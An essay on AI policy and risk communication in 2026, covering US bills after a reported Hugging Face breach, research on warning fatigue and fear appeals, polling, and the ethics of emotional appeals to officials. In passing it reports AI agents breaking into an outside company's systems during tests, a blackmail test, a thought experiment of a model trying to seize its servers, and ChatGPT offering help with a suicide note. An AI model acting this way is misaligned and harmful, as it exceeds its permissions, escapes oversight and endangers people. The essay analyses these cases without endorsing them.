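| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown ability, incident reports and government orders | In a House committee on 26 November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | A kill switch that companies control | Fast-track attempt blocked on 16 September |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal oversight of advanced AI, with limits on state laws | Under revision; Republican co-author not yet signed up to the changes |
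| American AI Security Act | Government review before release | Introduced on 10 November; in committee |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | A board to investigate major cyber incidents | Introduced in November |
| SAFE AI Act | Enforceable safety plans and disclosure of autonomous AI research | Outline published in November |

Congress had passed none of these bills. The American AI Security Act would let the National Security Agency examine a model for 30 days before release, with a possible extension (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). That review could still come too late if an accident happened during development. The ROOT CAUSE Act is better suited to finding out what a class of incidents has in common (ExecutiveGov, *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*). Its board would establish causes and recommend remedies but couldn't regulate anyone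 or assign legal blame.

At a House hearing on 2 December, Republicans and industry groups argued that the government should first enforce existing law. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, explains that this is difficult because the main federal hacking statute requires a specific intent to enter a computer without permission, and in many of these cases no human had asked the agent to break in. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, replied that people had designed the test environments and supervised the runs, and that the law could hold them to a standard of reasonable care. That standard would make people responsible for test design and supervision, where the July failure happened. But a victim can sue only after the damage is done and they have learned whose agent was responsible.

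### Too much alarm or too little law?

Some of the autumn's alarm looked like a cascade. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders suggested November's outages in email, banking and air travel might mark "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns". But Head Topics' *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* quotes the director of national intelligence as saying that an investigation had found no cyberattack. People who already had rogue agents in mind could easily see the outages as another example.

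Repetition alone didn't produce the hacks themselves. Separate disclosures by Anthropic and Meta add to the evidence, as do AISI's published test runs, but a hundred articles about the one breach at Hugging Face don't. Kuran and Sunstein's theory is a reason to count independent incidents instead of headlines, not to assume that widespread worry is mistaken.

Senator Brian Schatz thought Congress was doing too little and called it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until next year (Mills 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). The lack of a law after less than five months is only weak evidence for his view, because the EU needed about seven months to ban sexual deepfakes after the Grok scandal, even though it already had suitable legislation open for amendment.

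Having a suitable bill to attach a rule to may matter as much as the vividness of the event. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset strengthened a push for limits on chip exports. Members of Congress could try to add those limits to the annual defence bill, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported doing so. Lieu still hoped to pass the kill switch proposal before this Congress ended in January, but there was no comparable bill to attach it to.

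The next Congress may not find it much easier to pass AI rules. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, but McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, notes that Trump can veto their bills. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and perhaps 31 House Republicans. Everyone in Washington had a vivid example that autumn, and the obstacles to legislation were the calendar, the committees and the veto.

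Whether Congress did too little depends on which proposal is considered. The breach alone doesn't justify Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligent AI, whose supporters need evidence about much larger dangers. The failure to require a report when an agent attacks an outside computer, even during a test, is harder to defend. Such a rule would cost little and show whether these incidents were becoming more common. It would also supply the kind of accessible scientific database that Kuran and Sunstein recommended in 1999 to make people less dependent on popular impressions of risk. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't create such a database, because it exempts companies' non-public reports from freedom-of-information laws.

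## Why do vivid warnings sometimes wear off or get dismissed?

The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face was still prompting bills in Congress in November, but many vivid warnings lose their effect much sooner. People may move on to other news, or stop responding after too many false alarms. They may avoid a frightening subject because they see nothing they can do about it, or decide that the messenger or the victim isn't worth listening to. An adviser whose warning has failed needs to know which of these happened, because repeating the warning might help people who have forgotten it but would only irritate those who have heard too many.

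### How long a photograph lasts

In September 2015 a Syrian toddler, Alan Kurdi, drowned on the way to Greece, and newspapers around the world printed a photograph of his body on a Turkish beach. The war in Syria had already killed hundreds of thousands of people. Paul Slovic and three colleagues (2017) tracked Google searches and donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees. Searches about Syria and refugees jumped when the photograph appeared and fell back within about a month.

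In the week after the photograph, the fund received about 100 times as many daily donations as the week before and about 55 times as much money, so the average gift nearly halved. Donations began to fall in the second week, and most of the increase was gone after about six weeks.

Some of the effect lasted. Roughly ten times as many people signed up for monthly donations in September as in August, and few had cancelled by January. Like a donor setting up a monthly payment, legislators have to be moved only once to pass a law. If an adviser can expect a month of attention, it makes sense to use it to push for a measure that will keep working afterwards, such as a duty to report incidents.

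The study is better evidence of how fast attention fades than of what the photograph caused. It had no comparison country where nobody saw the photograph. In the same week, Germany also admitted thousands of refugees who had been stranded in Hungary, and some donors were probably responding to that news as well.

### Warnings that come to nothing

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more, other things being equal. This suggests that people who have experienced many false alarms are slower to take shelter.

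In a later survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states, JungKyu Rhys Lim and two colleagues (2019) found instead that a county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether residents said they took shelter. Residents' beliefs about the rate were also unrelated to the actual rate. Casualties are better evidence of behaviour than survey answers are, but if residents don't know their local rate, it is harder to see how it could affect them. It might do so if they remember only the last few alarms, or if local broadcasters sound less urgent where warnings often fail. The false-alarm effect is plausible, but the field evidence for it is mixed.

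OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 may be an example from AI. In February 2019 the company announced this text-writing model but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce spam or fake news. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

It isn't clear that this was a false alarm. OpenAI had said that misuse was possible, not certain, and people did later use more capable models for spam and fake news. But the delay can't explain much of the initial lack of apparent misuse, because two graduate students had published their own copy of the full-sized model in August. Critics of later warnings can cite the episode, but that doesn't show it made anyone less responsive to them.

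A warning about a 10 per cent risk should come to nothing nine times in ten. Suppose an adviser repeatedly gives a minister such warnings, and the minister thinks the adviser is equally likely to be accurate or alarmist. If the adviser is accurate, 10 per cent of the warnings come true; if alarmist, only 1 per cent do. The chance of ten warnings passing without a disaster is 35 per cent with an accurate adviser (0.9^10) and 90 per cent with an alarmist (0.99^10). After ten such warnings, the minister's confidence that the adviser is accurate should therefore fall from 50 to 28 per cent. The eleventh warning still implies a risk of about 3.5 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent for the first, so the minister should trust the adviser less but keep listening. Stating the probability each time makes it easier for the minister to judge how much to trust the adviser, because the stated probabilities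 can be checked against the record.

### Fear without a remedy

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a model of how people respond to frightening messages. In this model, people first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. Otherwise, they judge what Witte called efficacy, which is whether the recommended action works and whether they could carry it out. People who think both are true try to control the danger, while the others try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or resenting whoever raised it.

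Pensioners may throw away a leaflet about voice cloning if it warns only that any voice on the phone could be fake, without suggesting something easy they can do, such as agreeing a password with their families.

Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) tested such ideas in a meta-analysis of 248 samples with 27,372 people. Messages meant to frighten shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, compared with milder messages or none. This means that a random person who got the frightening message would respond more than a random person who didn't about 58 times in 100. The messages worked better when they included advice about efficacy and when they asked for a single action instead of a repeated one. They still worked without such advice, and the researchers found no circumstances in which they backfired.

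In an earlier, stricter analysis, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and two colleagues (2013) included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did. In those, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Just six studies qualified, so this is far from conclusive, but behaviour is usually what a communicator wants to change. Together, the two analyses suggest that a frightening message without a remedy is more likely to have no effect than to do harm.

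### Have extinction warnings failed?

Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors are more pessimistic about AI warnings in the 2025 paper from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). They argue that years of prominent warnings about extinction have produced no mass movement, and suggest three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Trippenbach and his co-authors work in campaigning and communications, and the paper is partly a case for the kind of campaign they would run. Its evidence therefore needs checking, though their interest is no reason to reject the argument.

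In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

This method can show only that people preferred some messages to others. Even if all 18 messages would have persuaded people to write to their representatives, one theme would still have come last. Participants didn't have to act on their choices, and there was no control group that saw no message. With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can also sharply lower a theme's average. A single line about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health, which would otherwise have been neutral.

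The argument about death is the weakest of the three. CFG's own best example of a story that engaged the public is Adam Raine's suicide. Public searches for "AI regulation" had been near zero until stories of such deaths appeared in August 2025. If reminders of death made people turn away, these stories should have failed to engage them too. Twenty-one laboratories also tried to repeat a classic test of the theory behind this argument and, in results published in 2022, found no effect from reminders of death.

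Personal relevance and efficacy better explain the difference between the two kinds of story. A parent can check a child's phone, but can't do much about a data centre in another country. Witte's model implies that the same extinction warning could make a voter feel helpless but spur a minister to act, because a minister can introduce a bill. The message test can't show whether this is true, because it sampled the general public.

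### Thinking less of the victim

Audiences can also protect themselves from a distressing story by deciding that the victim deserved it. In 1966 Melvin Lerner and Carolyn Simmons showed people what looked like live video of a woman receiving electric shocks for wrong answers. People who believed the shocks would continue rated her as less likeable than did people who thought the shocks were over. Lerner argued that people need to believe the world is fair, and that an innocent person's suffering threatens that belief unless they can find some fault in the victim.

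*Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2020) combined 55 experiments of this type, with 5,947 participants. On average, people rated a victim's character 0.15 standard deviations lower when the injustice was greater. This effect is small and may not exist. When the team assumed that researchers had moderately favoured publishing results that showed victims losing respect, the estimate fell to 0.04, and under a more severe assumption it reversed.

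The effect was larger when the material was more emotional. It was 0.30 standard deviations greater in experiments that used pictures or sound than in those that used text, and 0.60 greater when the suffering seemed to be happening in front of the participants. But the most emotional experiments were mostly the oldest, so changes in attitudes to victims over the years might explain the difference. Dawtry and colleagues therefore ran two experiments of their own in which they varied how emotional the material was, for example by showing either footage of a robbery or a written description of it. The more emotional versions made people think less of the victim.

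This is a reason to be cautious about filming Mrs Hale in tears, since some viewers might feel more for her but others might decide she was foolish. However, the experiments measured opinions of the victim's character, and people can think someone foolish and still support a law to protect her. Telling viewers how the bank could repay Mrs Hale might also make them less inclined to find fault with her. In one of the early experiments, people who believed the woman would be compensated rated her more favourably than people who thought she was being shocked without compensation.

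### Staged, self-interested or a hoax

AI warnings often have no victim to blame, so people who reject them usually attack the evidence or whoever presented it. They often complain that researchers staged the behaviour. This complaint points to a real weakness in the blackmail test, whose scenario Anthropic had tuned to two of its models. Researchers can address that weakness by trying scenarios that nobody has tuned. The complaint is much weaker against the Hugging Face breach, which nobody scripted and which hit a real company.

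Another complaint is that AI companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products or to burden smaller rivals with regulation. Many people are ready to believe this. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to want independent evidence, but it doesn't justify ignoring that evidence when it arrives. In this case, Hugging Face had reported the attack before OpenAI admitted its part in it.

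On 14 September, President Trump called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a "HOAX" and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy". Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports that he was responding to Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who had asked for more government oversight. Trump wondered when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

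That question is better evidence for the warnings than against them, because people are usually more believable when they say something that could cost them money. Trump was claiming that the rules would ruin the executives, which conflicts with a sceptic's possible reply that they expect to profit from the rules. People who dismiss the danger have interests too. Jensen Huang, who has called the risks overblown, runs a company that sells AI chips. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that Trump has bought millions of dollars' worth of shares in technology companies.

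Amodei had written that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in July might be able to take over the entire internet. Trump could have reasonably objected that a break-in at one company does not establish that future risk, let alone human extinction. Further evidence could address that objection. Instead he called the warnings a "hoax", which implies that people made the danger up, and offered no fact about AI to support this. He compared the warnings to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, which gives his supporters a reason to distrust the next warning before they hear it.

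It is useful to ask people who dismiss a warning what result would change their minds. A critic of staged tests can easily name one, but someone who thinks every warning is part of a conspiracy may see new evidence as part of it too.

### Would catching a model be enough?

Developers may resist alarming evidence too, even when it comes from their own systems. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued this in 2024 with a thought experiment in which a company catches one of its models trying to take control of the servers it runs on. The safety staff want to withdraw the model. Their colleagues reply that models do strange things all the time, and that this one may have been imitating stories about AIs that escape. Withdrawing it would also be very expensive and help competitors. Shlegeris wasn't sure that the safety staff would persuade them.

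Some of these replies concern the evidence, and others concern the cost of withdrawing the model. Researchers could investigate whether the model was imitating a story by repeating the situation with the details changed, but more transcripts would not reduce the cost of withdrawal. A manager whose real worry is competitors may still find it easier to say that the evidence is weak. A company could make this harder by writing down in advance which findings would lead it to withdraw a model.

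The events of 2026 partly tested how far a real incident can move developers. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to slow AI development. Altman, whose company's agents had carried it out, agreed that slowing down would be worth the drawbacks. So a real incident can at least lead developers to call publicly for a slower pace. But Altman also said the companies would need their government's help with international coordination, which fits Shlegeris's point that fear of competitors can keep a developer from acting even after it accepts the evidence.

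### Did the incidents of 2026 change public opinion?

If the public had warning fatigue, concern about AI should have levelled off or fallen as incidents accumulated. The best evidence comes from polls that repeat the same question. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports the results from before the breach. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes Reuters and Ipsos polling on AI's effect on society. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) covers whether people were more concerned than excited, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares worries about extinction in 2023 and 2026.

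| Share of Americans | Before the breach | After the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Expect more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| See a negative effect on society | No higher than 39% (from March 2026) | 36% (August), 39% (September) |
| More concerned than excited | 37% (2021), 52% (June 2026) | – |
| Liberals concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
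| Conservatives concerned that AI will end humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |

The breach and the warnings that followed seem to have left overall concern roughly unchanged. Quinnipiac's two-point fall is well within the margin of error. The three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll between August and September is also weak evidence of a change. If both samples were about the size of September's (1,277 people), chance alone would produce a difference that large more than one time in ten.

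Most of the measured increase came earlier. Quinnipiac's figure had risen by 11 points in the year before March 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, published eight days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, reports a similar rise in a Bentley–Gallup poll, from 31 to nearly 40 per cent in a year. Concern about jobs probably contributed more to these increases than concern about rogue agents. In the March poll, 70 per cent of people expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up 14 points from a year before.

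The headline of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), on a poll from 18 to 21 September, suggests a sharper change than the plateau some pollsters described. In that poll, 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. The national average could therefore stay stable while one group becomes more worried and another less so.

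Worry about extinction has become clearly divided by politics since 2023, when conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals. Liberals have since become more worried, while conservatives' concern has hardly fallen. Trump's "hoax" posts may have kept conservatives' worry from rising as liberals' did, but the polls can't show whether the posts had any effect, because the two were taken three years apart and much else happened in between.

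The polls also give little sign that people had stopped paying attention. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent said they had followed reports of leading AI companies' appeals to slow down. In October, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed them down.

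People's worries did not simply follow the summer's headlines about agents acting on their own. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about autonomous agents. An October poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* found that 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computers, while 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. Without earlier answers to the same questions, nobody can tell whether the breach raised either figure. If pollsters asked the same people the same question every month, they could compare answers from just before and after the next incident.

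## Are emotional appeals to officials legitimate persuasion or manipulation?

A more careful critic than Trump could accept every word of a warning about AI and still object to how it influences the listener. An adviser who tells the minister about Mrs Hale says nothing false, but may have picked her because she lost five times the median sum, which makes her case more frightening than a typical victim's. Whether that is manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined, and philosophers disagree about the definition.

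### Four accounts and their counterexamples

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with Irving, who wants to change Tonya's mind about a plan and has run out of good arguments. He could nag her, make her feel guilty, or heighten her fears about the plan. Most people would call all three manipulation, as distinct from coercion and rational persuasion, but it is surprisingly hard to say what they have in common.

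One suggestion is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this would fit subliminal advertising, if it worked as well as people imagine, but it doesn't fit Irving's guilt trip, because Tonya can't feel guilty without thinking about what she has done. If bypassing reason instead means any influence that doesn't work by giving reasons, the definition includes too much. A graphic picture of a smoker's lungs may teach a smoker nothing new, yet it isn't obviously manipulative.

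The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to put people into faulty mental states. A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is focused on something that matters less to the choice. On this account, an adviser could manipulate a minister while giving them only true beliefs, by making them dwell on a less relevant fact.

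Nagging is a counterexample to Noggle's account of manipulation, because a parent who gives in and buys the phone may have the same beliefs and feelings about phones as before. Noggle has since replied that such a parent makes a different kind of mistake, by acting against their own better judgment. Another difficulty is whose standards count. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's account as centred on the influencer, and Noggle's early version counts a mental state as faulty if the influencer thinks it is. On that version, an activist who sincerely believed that panic was the right response to AI could terrify a minister without manipulating them.

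*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) defines an attempt to influence people as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage their capacity for reflection and deliberation. The word "sufficiently" keeps the definition from covering a friend's cheerful tone of voice and makes manipulation a matter of degree, but somebody still has to decide how much reflection is enough.

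Sunstein himself gives a possible counterexample. People don't normally deliberate about whether they like a food, and they don't need to, but using vivid pictures to put someone off their favourite dish might still be manipulation. In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) now writes of influence that fails to respect the capacity for reflective choice, but the word "respect" raises the same difficulty.

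Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. This explains why people feel played when they discover it. But Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses an advertisement from Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign that counts against any such definition. It showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, insinuating that Johnson's opponent was likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite it as a classic case of manipulation, although its appeal to fear was quite open. A defender of the definition could answer that viewers who see how an advertisement is trying to influence them can weigh it like anything else, and that being moved by a bad reason isn't the same as being manipulated. That answer is consistent, but many people are more confident that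 the advertisement was manipulative than they are in any definition of manipulation.

Advisers can assess emotional appeals before philosophers agree on what manipulation is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill has suggested that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether that feature is a problem.

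### The argument against vivid appeals

The case against showing officials vivid material has three premises: vivid appeals exploit known biases, exploiting a bias bypasses reason, and officials owe the public reasoned decisions. If all three hold, anyone who makes a vivid appeal to an official is helping that official fail in their duty.

The premise about biases is only partly true, since identified victims and vivid wording have weak effects at most. But the Chilean politicians trusted one patient over a complaint rate, and an adviser can reasonably expect the minister to remember Mrs Hale and forget the rate. An adviser who tries to exploit a bias that turns out not to exist has still tried to manipulate the minister, though Sunstein thinks the ethical objection is stronger when the attempt succeeds.

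The claim that exploiting a bias bypasses reason is harder to defend. A minister who remembers Mrs Hale's story can still reason about it, and the problem is that the reasoning leaves out the rate. Some framing is also unavoidable. A surgeon has to mention either the 90 per cent survival rate or the 10 per cent death rate first, and patients are more likely to choose the operation if they hear about survival. Some people conclude that choosing the frame deliberately is acceptable.

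Some influence on officials is unavoidable, but that doesn't make every form of it legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a packed subway train. He can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Similarly, an adviser has to open a briefing with something, but is still responsible for choosing a case because it will mislead.

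The premise about duty is the most secure, and it changes who can complain about being wronged. If Irving frightens Tonya out of a holiday, he wrongs Tonya, but when an adviser frightens the minister into delaying bank transfers, millions of customers live with the result. Sunstein thinks people can make manipulation acceptable by consenting to it, as they do when they go to a sad film. But a minister who asks to be frightened gives up only their own right to complain, because they have no authority to give up the public's.

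### Can a feeling be a good reason?

Officials' duty to decide by reason rules out emotional appeals only if emotion is opposed to reason. Martha Nussbaum argues in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) that emotions are judgments of value. On her view, a mourner's grief is itself the judgment that someone irreplaceable has died, not a side effect of that judgment.

Sabine Roeser, a Dutch philosopher of technology, similarly argues that sympathy, indignation and fear can alert people to moral features of a risk that they would miss if they only multiplied probability by harm. These include whether the people at risk chose it and whether somebody else benefits. A senator who felt indignant that ChatGPT had offered to help a 16-year-old write a suicide note had noticed something important that nobody could learn from the share of users who mention suicide.

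Sunstein tries to stay out of this dispute. He points out that someone can accept that emotions are judgments of value and still object to influence that discourages people from thinking about the values involved. That seems right, since a minister can have a fitting feeling without having thought about it.

Defenders of emotional appeals also argue that dry statistics distort judgment by numbing people. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and two colleagues found that people were less willing to support aid that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp of 250,000 than aid that would save the same number in a camp of 11,000. Perhaps a story can restore the concern that people lose when faced with large numbers.

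The evidence supports only a modest version of this argument. In the studies by Moche and colleagues, less identifying information weakened people's feelings but not their generosity. If a statistic only makes readers calmer, it is hard to say that it has distorted their decision.

Numbers can also mislead by alarming people. Sunstein imagines officials warning people that skipping a precaution will triple their chance of dying from heart disease, when the chance would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. He considers this mildly manipulative, though possibly justified if it saves a number of lives across a large population. An adviser who replaces Mrs Hale with the word "triple" therefore still faces the ethical problem.

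Nussbaum and Roeser give good reasons for letting officials feel something, but their arguments don't make a single case evidence of how common the harm is. Distress at what happened to Mrs Hale is equally fitting whether she was the only victim or one of 4,800, so the minister's distress can't tell him or her which is true. In Noggle's terms, the minister may feel the right emotion but still focus on the wrong thing, because the number of people a delay would protect matters more to the decision than the sound of crying on the phone.

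Some decisions don't depend on how common a harm is, as the suicide note case showed. But an official who has to choose between two fraud squads, or decide how many inspectors to hire, needs to know how often the harm occurs. A moving case can be good evidence that a harm is serious but poor evidence that it is common. An adviser who knows this and lets the minister mistake seriousness for frequency can be accused of manipulation, even if the minister's feelings fit the case.

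### What is different about officials

If manipulation depends on how much reflection an appeal allows, the same appeal could be manipulative for one audience and acceptable for another. When a fraudster phones Mrs Hale, she has to decide alone and within hours, whereas the minister can pass the Hale note to an analyst, ask how the adviser found her, and wait a week. That difference is a reason to tolerate more vividness in a briefing than in a sales call.

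But the experiments on politicians give little reason to think that they judge evidence better than other people do. Staff can help only if someone consults them, and even a good analyst won't ask about failed rehearsals without knowing that rehearsals took place.

Officials also hear from opposing lobbyists, which may correct some distortions. Suppose the banks bring in a couple whose house purchase collapsed because of a delayed transfer. The minister has now met people harmed by the fraud and by the delay, but can't tell from two extreme cases how common either harm is, or whether delays would prevent more losses than they cause. People who can't afford a lobbyist may also have nobody to present their case.

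A lobbyist can expose a rival's selective example by asking how many other cases there were, without using a misleading example in return. This is one response to lobbyists who might say that honesty is impractical when the other side is dishonest.

People who expect AI to kill everyone may find these concerns about manipulation excessive. In one version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's story, Tonya is a terrorist who has hidden a bomb and Irving is the interrogator who has to find it. Hardly anyone thinks it would be wrong, all things considered, for Irving to manipulate her. On a common view, manipulation is presumptively wrong but other considerations can outweigh the wrong, so the size of the danger matters.

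The story is a poor comparison for AI, though. The bomb in the story certainly exists, whereas the minister is still trying to find out how likely an AI disaster is, and manipulation would take away the means of doing so. Tonya wants the bomb to go off, but the minister presumably doesn't want a catastrophe and might respond to an honest warning. Even when manipulation is justified, an honest method is better if it would work. Someone convinced that millions will die waiting for cures if AI is delayed could claim the same exemption, and the minister would then have two advisers who both thought the stakes entitled them to mislead.

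### Schneider's double bind

Climate scientists faced this conflict long before AI companies did. In 1989 the climatologist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine that scientists are bound to tell the whole truth, with every caveat. But he said they also want to make the world better, which requires public support won through media coverage, and this pushes them to offer frightening scenarios and mention few doubts. He said each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both." Critics often left out that last sentence when they quoted him as proof that climate scientists exaggerate.

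Schneider later recommended using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and providing longer documents for anyone who wants the caveats. This is better advice than his earlier remark about balancing effectiveness and honesty, which suggests that a little dishonesty could be acceptable.

Robert Keohane, Melissa Lane and Michael Oppenheimer (2014) proposed five ethical principles for communicating science under uncertainty: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, transparency about the process, and disclosure of how uncertain the conclusions are. They regard some of these as important in themselves and others as means that scientists may trade off against one another. For example, a scientist might reasonably give a minister a rounder number than a colleague would want, because the minister can use it.

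Their main case shows that cautious numbers can mislead too. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, which scientists didn't know how to estimate. The panel disclosed this, but a reader who remembered only the range could easily underestimate the danger. An AI laboratory would make a similar mistake if it reported a test result with a precise margin of error but left out the much larger uncertainty about how the system behaves in ordinary use.

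*Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide for organisations that work on existential risk, advises that the emotion a message produces should fit the issue and that people should be able to act on it, as Witte's model also implies. The guide also says that communicators cross an ethical line when they omit conflicting information in order to persuade.

The rule about matching the emotion to the issue is hard to apply when people disagree about the size of the danger. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20 per cent may think terror is appropriate, while someone who puts it at 0.01 per cent will call the same message a scare tactic. The rule about omissions is easier to apply, because both people can check what the message left out.

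### Five appeals to a minister

None of the following appeals bypasses reason in the literal sense, so the table leaves that account out.

| Appeal | Faulty mental state? | Too little reflection? | Hidden influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bereaved parent testifies | Only if one death seems typical of many | Not if officials can question the evidence | No |
| A demonstration picked from many undisclosed failures | Yes, a false belief about reliability | Yes | Yes |
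| A deepfake of the minister, announced beforehand | Perhaps, if the minister dwells on their own exposure | Depends on the discussion afterwards | No |
| A scenario labelled as fiction | Perhaps, if it seems too likely | Depends on whether other outcomes are discussed | Partly |
| A demonstration by a company that gains from the rule it favours | Not because of the gain alone | Not because of the gain alone | Only if the company hides its interest |

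The bereaved parent's appeal is the most emotional of the five and among the easiest to defend. Officials know why the parent has come, and grief is a fitting response to a child's death. The risk is pressure, which some philosophers count as a form of manipulation. Few senators want to challenge a grieving father in public, so doubtful claims in his testimony may go unquestioned. A committee could avoid this by having a different witness answer questions about the chat logs and the number of similar cases known. If an organisation chose the parent because the case is unusual but presents it as typical, the organisation is at fault, and the parent may not know.

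The selected demonstration is manipulative on all three accounts in the table. The minister's reasoning may be excellent, but it depends on the number of attempts, which the demonstrator has hidden. Hiding it would be just as bad if the system had done something dull, so emotion isn't what makes the demonstration manipulative. Officials who worry about tearful testimony should probably worry more about hidden attempts.

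Whether playing a minister a deepfake of their own voice is manipulation depends largely on what the minister knows. If the adviser plays a recording in which the minister seems to confess to taking a bribe, and waits ten seconds before explaining, the adviser has used a trick to cause panic. If the adviser gives a warning and gets permission first, the influence is open. The minister learns that software can copy their voice, which may be easier to copy than a pensioner's because hours of their speeches are available. The minister's own worry may therefore be justified, but it may be a mistake to assume that ordinary people are equally exposed. The minister would learn more about the risk to ordinary people from a clone of the voice of a volunteer who has posted one short video, although that demonstration would be less exciting.

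The fictional scenario is honestly labelled, but its influence is partly hidden because the minister may not notice that picturing the disaster has made it seem more likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, playing on people's emotions in a drama doesn't seem wrong at all, but the minister, unlike theatregoers who come to be moved, has come to make a decision. The adviser could reduce the hidden influence by estimating the chance of each step, or by adding a second scenario that starts in the same way and ends well.

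The company's motive to exaggerate doesn't by itself make the demonstration misleading, but Sunstein thinks self-interest strengthens the objection to any manipulation that does occur. On Michael Klenk's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, people manipulate when they don't care whether their method shows the audience a real reason. By that standard, a company that would have shown officials whatever worked has manipulated them, even if what it showed them happened to be sound.

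When Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to members of Congress, the members at least knew whose product it was. They also needed to know which rules the company wanted and how those rules would affect its competitors. Similarly, when a campaign group appeals to officials, they need to know if its donations rise when people are frightened.

### Cures and the race with China

People who favour fast development also use vivid appeals, and they should meet the same standards. A launch video that shows only the best of 30 takes is no better than a frightening demonstration selected the same way. Suppose the company behind the scan-reading software brings in the patient whose tumour two radiologists had missed. The minister's relief is appropriate, and the patient has a right to speak. But the minister also needs to know how many scans the software read, how many tumours it missed, how many healthy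 people were sent for biopsies because of it, and how radiologists did on the same scans.

Appeals to the race with China are harder to test because there is only one race, so there is no rate to report. They work more like fictional scenarios. They describe drones over Taiwan or a Chinese model in every American hospital, and rely on fear of a rival country to persuade the official. Noggle's examples of political manipulation include a leader who appeals to xenophobia to win support for aggressive military action. But fear of a foreign government isn't always xenophobic, and a hostile state with better AI could be a real danger. An honest appeal would explain how the speaker measured each country's progress and how the proposed rule would affect the gap between them.

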